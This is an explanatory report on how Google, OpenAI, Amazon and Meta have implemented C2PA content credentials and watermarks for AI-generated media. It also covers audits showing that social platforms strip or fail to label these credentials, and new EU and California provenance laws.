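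A credential reaches a viewer only if a tool adds it, a platform keeps it when someone uploads the file, and an app shows it. Different companies often control these steps. A platform can read a credential during upload, put its own label on the post and then discard the credential. Viewers see the label, but they can't check who signed the credential.

### Google

In September 2024, seven months after joining, Google announced plans for three services. *How we’re increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA* (Richardson, 2024) said that Search's "About this image" panel, which gives background information, would start to show whether AI tools had made or edited an image, if the image had C2PA metadata. Google's ad systems were starting to read the metadata too, and Google hoped to use it to enforce its ad policies. Google was still exploring how to tell YouTube viewers that footage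 came from a camera.

YouTube introduced its camera label the next month. The label requires recording and editing tools that support version 2.1 or later of the standard, and The Verge (2024) predicted that viewers wouldn't see it regularly for a long time. Google had helped write version 2.1 earlier that year, so few products could have supported it yet. Google Search had followed by mid-2025. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, reported that "About this image" had the same version requirement and also required a certificate from an authority on C2PA's trust list.

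Google's plan for ads is the hardest to check. Google tells people that an ad contains AI content when the advertiser has declared it, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Outsiders can't see whether Google also uses credentials to enforce its policies, as it planned.

Google has done its most thorough work on phones, which Richardson's plans didn't mention. The Pixel 10's camera app adds credentials to ordinary photographs as well as AI-edited ones. Google (2025) reported that the app had reached Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating that C2PA's conformance program then defined. To get a certificate, the phone proves to Google that it is a genuine device running the genuine app, without identifying its owner. It uses each key to sign only one image, so nobody can link two photos by comparing their keys. It also has a secure clock, so it can time-stamp photos offline.

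Google said it marks ordinary photographs because people tend to assume that everything without a label is real if platforms label only AI images. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. Google would rather divide media into files that carry proof of how they were made and files that don't. This approach also has a risk, because most genuine photos will have no such proof for years.

Google took longer to mark the output of its image generators. In November 2025, 21 months after joining, it began adding C2PA metadata to images from its new model, Nano Banana Pro. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) said this would apply to images made in the Gemini app, Google Ads and Vertex AI, a cloud service for developers.

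In May 2026, Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* announced that people could now check Content Credentials in Gemini, and that the same check would come to Search and Chrome "in the coming months". It is unclear whether the check had reached either by late 2026. Search already had "About this image", but a check in Chrome could matter more because it might work on websites that show no labels of their own.

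Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* lists several limits on the Gemini check. In August 2026 it worked only for signed-in users, on the web and on Android but not yet on iPhones. It supports credentials that follow version 2.2 or later of the standard and come from products C2PA has certified, and it may treat others as invalid or untrusted. It also can't read credentials that an app stores online instead of in the file, so it can't use the online backups that C2PA recommends.

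People also have to be suspicious enough of a picture to upload it to Gemini. Google Photos takes less effort to use, since Google says it displays summaries such as "Media captured with a camera" and "Edited with AI tools" alongside a photo's other details.

YouTube made its AI labels more prominent in May 2026. It moved the label for realistic AI content from the description to just below the player, or onto the video itself for Shorts. YouTube also began to label videos automatically when its systems detect significant AI use. Creators can usually remove a label they think is wrong, but not if C2PA metadata shows that the video is entirely AI-generated, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*.

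YouTube's help page *Disclosing use of GenAI content* describes the rule more broadly, as covering any "content that contains C2PA metadata". This presumably means metadata that records the use of AI. Otherwise, genuine footage from a Pixel phone would get an AI label that its owner couldn't remove.

### OpenAI

OpenAI promised to add credentials to images from DALL·E 3, and to Sora videos once Sora was public. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it did both and also marked images from DALL·E 3's successor.

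OpenAI said publicly that it added credentials to all Sora videos, but The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that the version for software developers added neither credentials nor a visible watermark. A reporter at The Decoder found that the download button kept a video's credentials, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them. This was one quick test, but it shows that an ordinary user could easily lose the credentials by accident.

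The Sora promise now matters mainly for videos already in circulation. OpenAI closed the app on 26 April 2026 and scheduled the developers' version to close on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

In May 2026 OpenAI started adding Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, while keeping the C2PA credentials. It also announced that it had passed C2PA's conformance program, and it opened a public tool that checks for both the watermark and the credentials. In July it extended the watermark to audio, which doesn't carry the credentials, according to an OpenAI help page.

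OpenAI had doubted for some time that metadata was enough. Before May, its help page warned that metadata was "not a silver bullet" and that most social media platforms removed it from uploaded images. *It's make or break time for AI labeling systems* (Weatherbed, 2026) records this wording, which OpenAI replaced when it adopted SynthID.

Google's and OpenAI's checking tools don't yet work together fully. In August 2026 Gemini could recognise SynthID only on content from Google's tools, and OpenAI's checker covered only content from OpenAI's. If ChatGPT had made the picture of the flooded high street, Gemini could identify it from the credential while the file was intact. After a friend took a screenshot, only the SynthID watermark would remain, and Gemini couldn't recognise it even though Google developed SynthID. The viewer would have to guess that the picture came from OpenAI and try OpenAI's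 tool.

### Amazon

Amazon promised to attach credentials to Titan images and to support them in MediaConvert, its video conversion service. MediaConvert now appears to support them, since its settings for MP4 files include an option to create a C2PA record, sign it with the customer's own key and embed it in the converted video. Customers have to turn the option on, so its effect depends on how many broadcasters do.

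Amazon has since introduced Nova Canvas for images and Nova Reel for video, and its promise about Titan doesn't cover either. Neither the Post nor the later audits tested any Amazon model. The public rarely knows when an image came from one, because Amazon sells these models to businesses that publish the results under their own names.

### What happens to files on social platforms

In an October 2025 test, The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that the file contained credentials issued by OpenAI, and posted it to eight major social platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube indicated that the video wasn't real, in a notice that viewers had to open the description to see. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

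One video can't show how often platforms label AI content. It is better evidence that they remove credentials, since platforms tend to process similar uploads in the same way and all eight removed them. The credentials were intact when the file arrived, so the platforms can't claim they were already missing. None of the four companies promised to preserve credentials when it joined the committee, so the removal broke no promise made then, but it made the promises to add credentials much less useful. Christa Muldoon, a Google spokesperson, told the Post that "adoption will take time".

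Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger audit the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings and told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress.

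Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The table combines Indicator's scores with IPTC's analysis of whose content each platform recognised.

| Platform | Share labelled | Whose content it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All of Google's and OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
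| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Some of Meta's |

These percentages depend heavily on the mix of files that Indicator chose. A platform that recognised content from two of the three companies would score 67%, as LinkedIn did, if each company had supplied a third of the files. LinkedIn would have scored 100% if the test had used only OpenAI images. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the share of all AI content on LinkedIn that has a label, but they are very useful for finding where the system fails.

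One cause of failure is that the companies mark their files differently. Google and OpenAI both record AI use in a signed C2PA credential, but they use different versions of the specification. Pinterest's software could read OpenAI's simpler records but not Google's more complex ones. Meta writes the same information in IPTC photo metadata, an older format that news agencies use for captions and credits, and LinkedIn doesn't check that metadata. IPTC recommends that AI companies use both formats, which seems sensible and easy, although IPTC has an interest in promoting its own format.

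Adopting the same standard hasn't been enough for these companies to read each other's files. The problem looks solvable, since LinkedIn could read both Google's and OpenAI's credentials. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and only needed to make it a priority.

### Meta

Meta's main commitment was to label AI-generated images. In a February 2024 statement that IPTC quoted, Meta said it was building tools to find the "AI generated" information in C2PA and IPTC metadata so that it could label images from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock.

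The first version of the label, in May 2024, read "Made with AI", and photographers objected almost immediately. Editing software such as Photoshop recorded when someone had used an AI feature, even for a small touch-up, and Meta put the same label on those photos as on entirely AI-generated pictures. Meta gave the same explanation in its Partnership on AI case study, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*.

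In July Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info", but PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) pointed out that the same images still got it. In September Meta moved the label on edited images into a menu, which addressed more of the photographers' complaint. They objected mostly to how Meta summarised the metadata. A Content Credential can list "created" and "edited" as separate actions, so the format allows a more accurate label than "Made with AI".

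The March 2026 audit casts doubt on whether Instagram acts on Content Credentials at all. IPTC concluded from the results that Instagram seems to check IPTC metadata but not C2PA. If so, Meta wasn't doing what C2PA had praised it for when it joined. But Weatherbed wrote in May 2026 that Instagram does check images for C2PA information. Both could be right, because Instagram might read the credentials without showing users a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

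Meta's automatic "AI info" labelling also works only on still images. For video and sound, Meta relies on uploaders to disclose their use of AI, or on its own policy staff to step in. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, criticised this in March 2026 in a case about an AI-generated video of destroyed buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa. The video had more than 700,000 views on Facebook, and the page that posted it claimed to be a news source, so it was unlikely to disclose that the video was AI-generated. Meta didn't break its 2024 promise, which covered only images, but the gap has become more serious as AI video has improved.

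Indicator found in March 2026 that Meta didn't seem to add Content Credentials to images and videos from meta.ai. The Oversight Board cited a study that found them on some output from Meta's AI tools. Either way, Meta attaches credentials much less consistently than Google or OpenAI. When it joined the steering committee, Meta promised only to read other companies' credentials, so this too doesn't break a commitment.

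The Oversight Board recommended that Meta attach credentials to everything its AI tools make and show credentials to users wherever they exist. Meta replied on 8 May 2026. According to *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, by Board co-chair Khaled Mansour, Meta described three of the Board's seven recommendations as partially implemented and said it was exploring stronger content credentials. Mansour called partial implementation "not good enough".

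Later that month Google announced that Instagram would start labeling photos and videos that carry a camera's credentials, including those from Pixel phones. Meta didn't answer Weatherbed's questions about how the labels would look or which cameras they would cover, and it is unclear whether the labels have appeared.

### Do watermarks solve the problem?

The companies usually respond to findings like these by saying that metadata is easy to lose and needs a watermark as a backup, which is also the reason OpenAI gave for adopting SynthID. This explains the problem with screenshots, but it is less convincing for the Post's test, where the credentials survived until the platforms removed them. The platforms could have read the credentials first and labeled the video. Watermarks also help only if a platform looks for them. Google introduced SynthID in 2023, so content from its tools should have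 carried the watermark in Indicator's 2025 audit, yet YouTube, which Google owns, still regularly failed to label it.

All three tests took place before May 2026, when OpenAI adopted SynthID and YouTube began its automatic detection, so they can't show how well credentials and watermarks work together now. Weatherbed had seen fact-checkers cite SynthID several times when debunking fakes, but had rarely seen anyone use C2PA successfully for this. That is one journalist's impression, though it fits the evidence that platforms remove credentials. Credentials and watermarks don't help with pictures from generators that add neither, and Weatherbed doubted that many developers of the open-source models behind the worst deepfakes would adopt them.

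### What the law now requires

Some of these voluntary promises are becoming legal duties. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way since 2 August 2026, although an amendment appears to have given systems already on the market until 2 December. OpenAI cited the Act in October when it extended its provenance work to text in the EU. California's AI Transparency Act, which also took effect on 2 August, requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. From 1 January 2027 it will also require large online platforms to make provenance information "conspicuously available", as the Post reported, and forbid them to strip it knowingly where this is technically avoidable. Unlike the EU rule for providers, California's law therefore covers preserving and showing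 credentials, where the four companies promised least. Neither law requires companies to use C2PA's standard.
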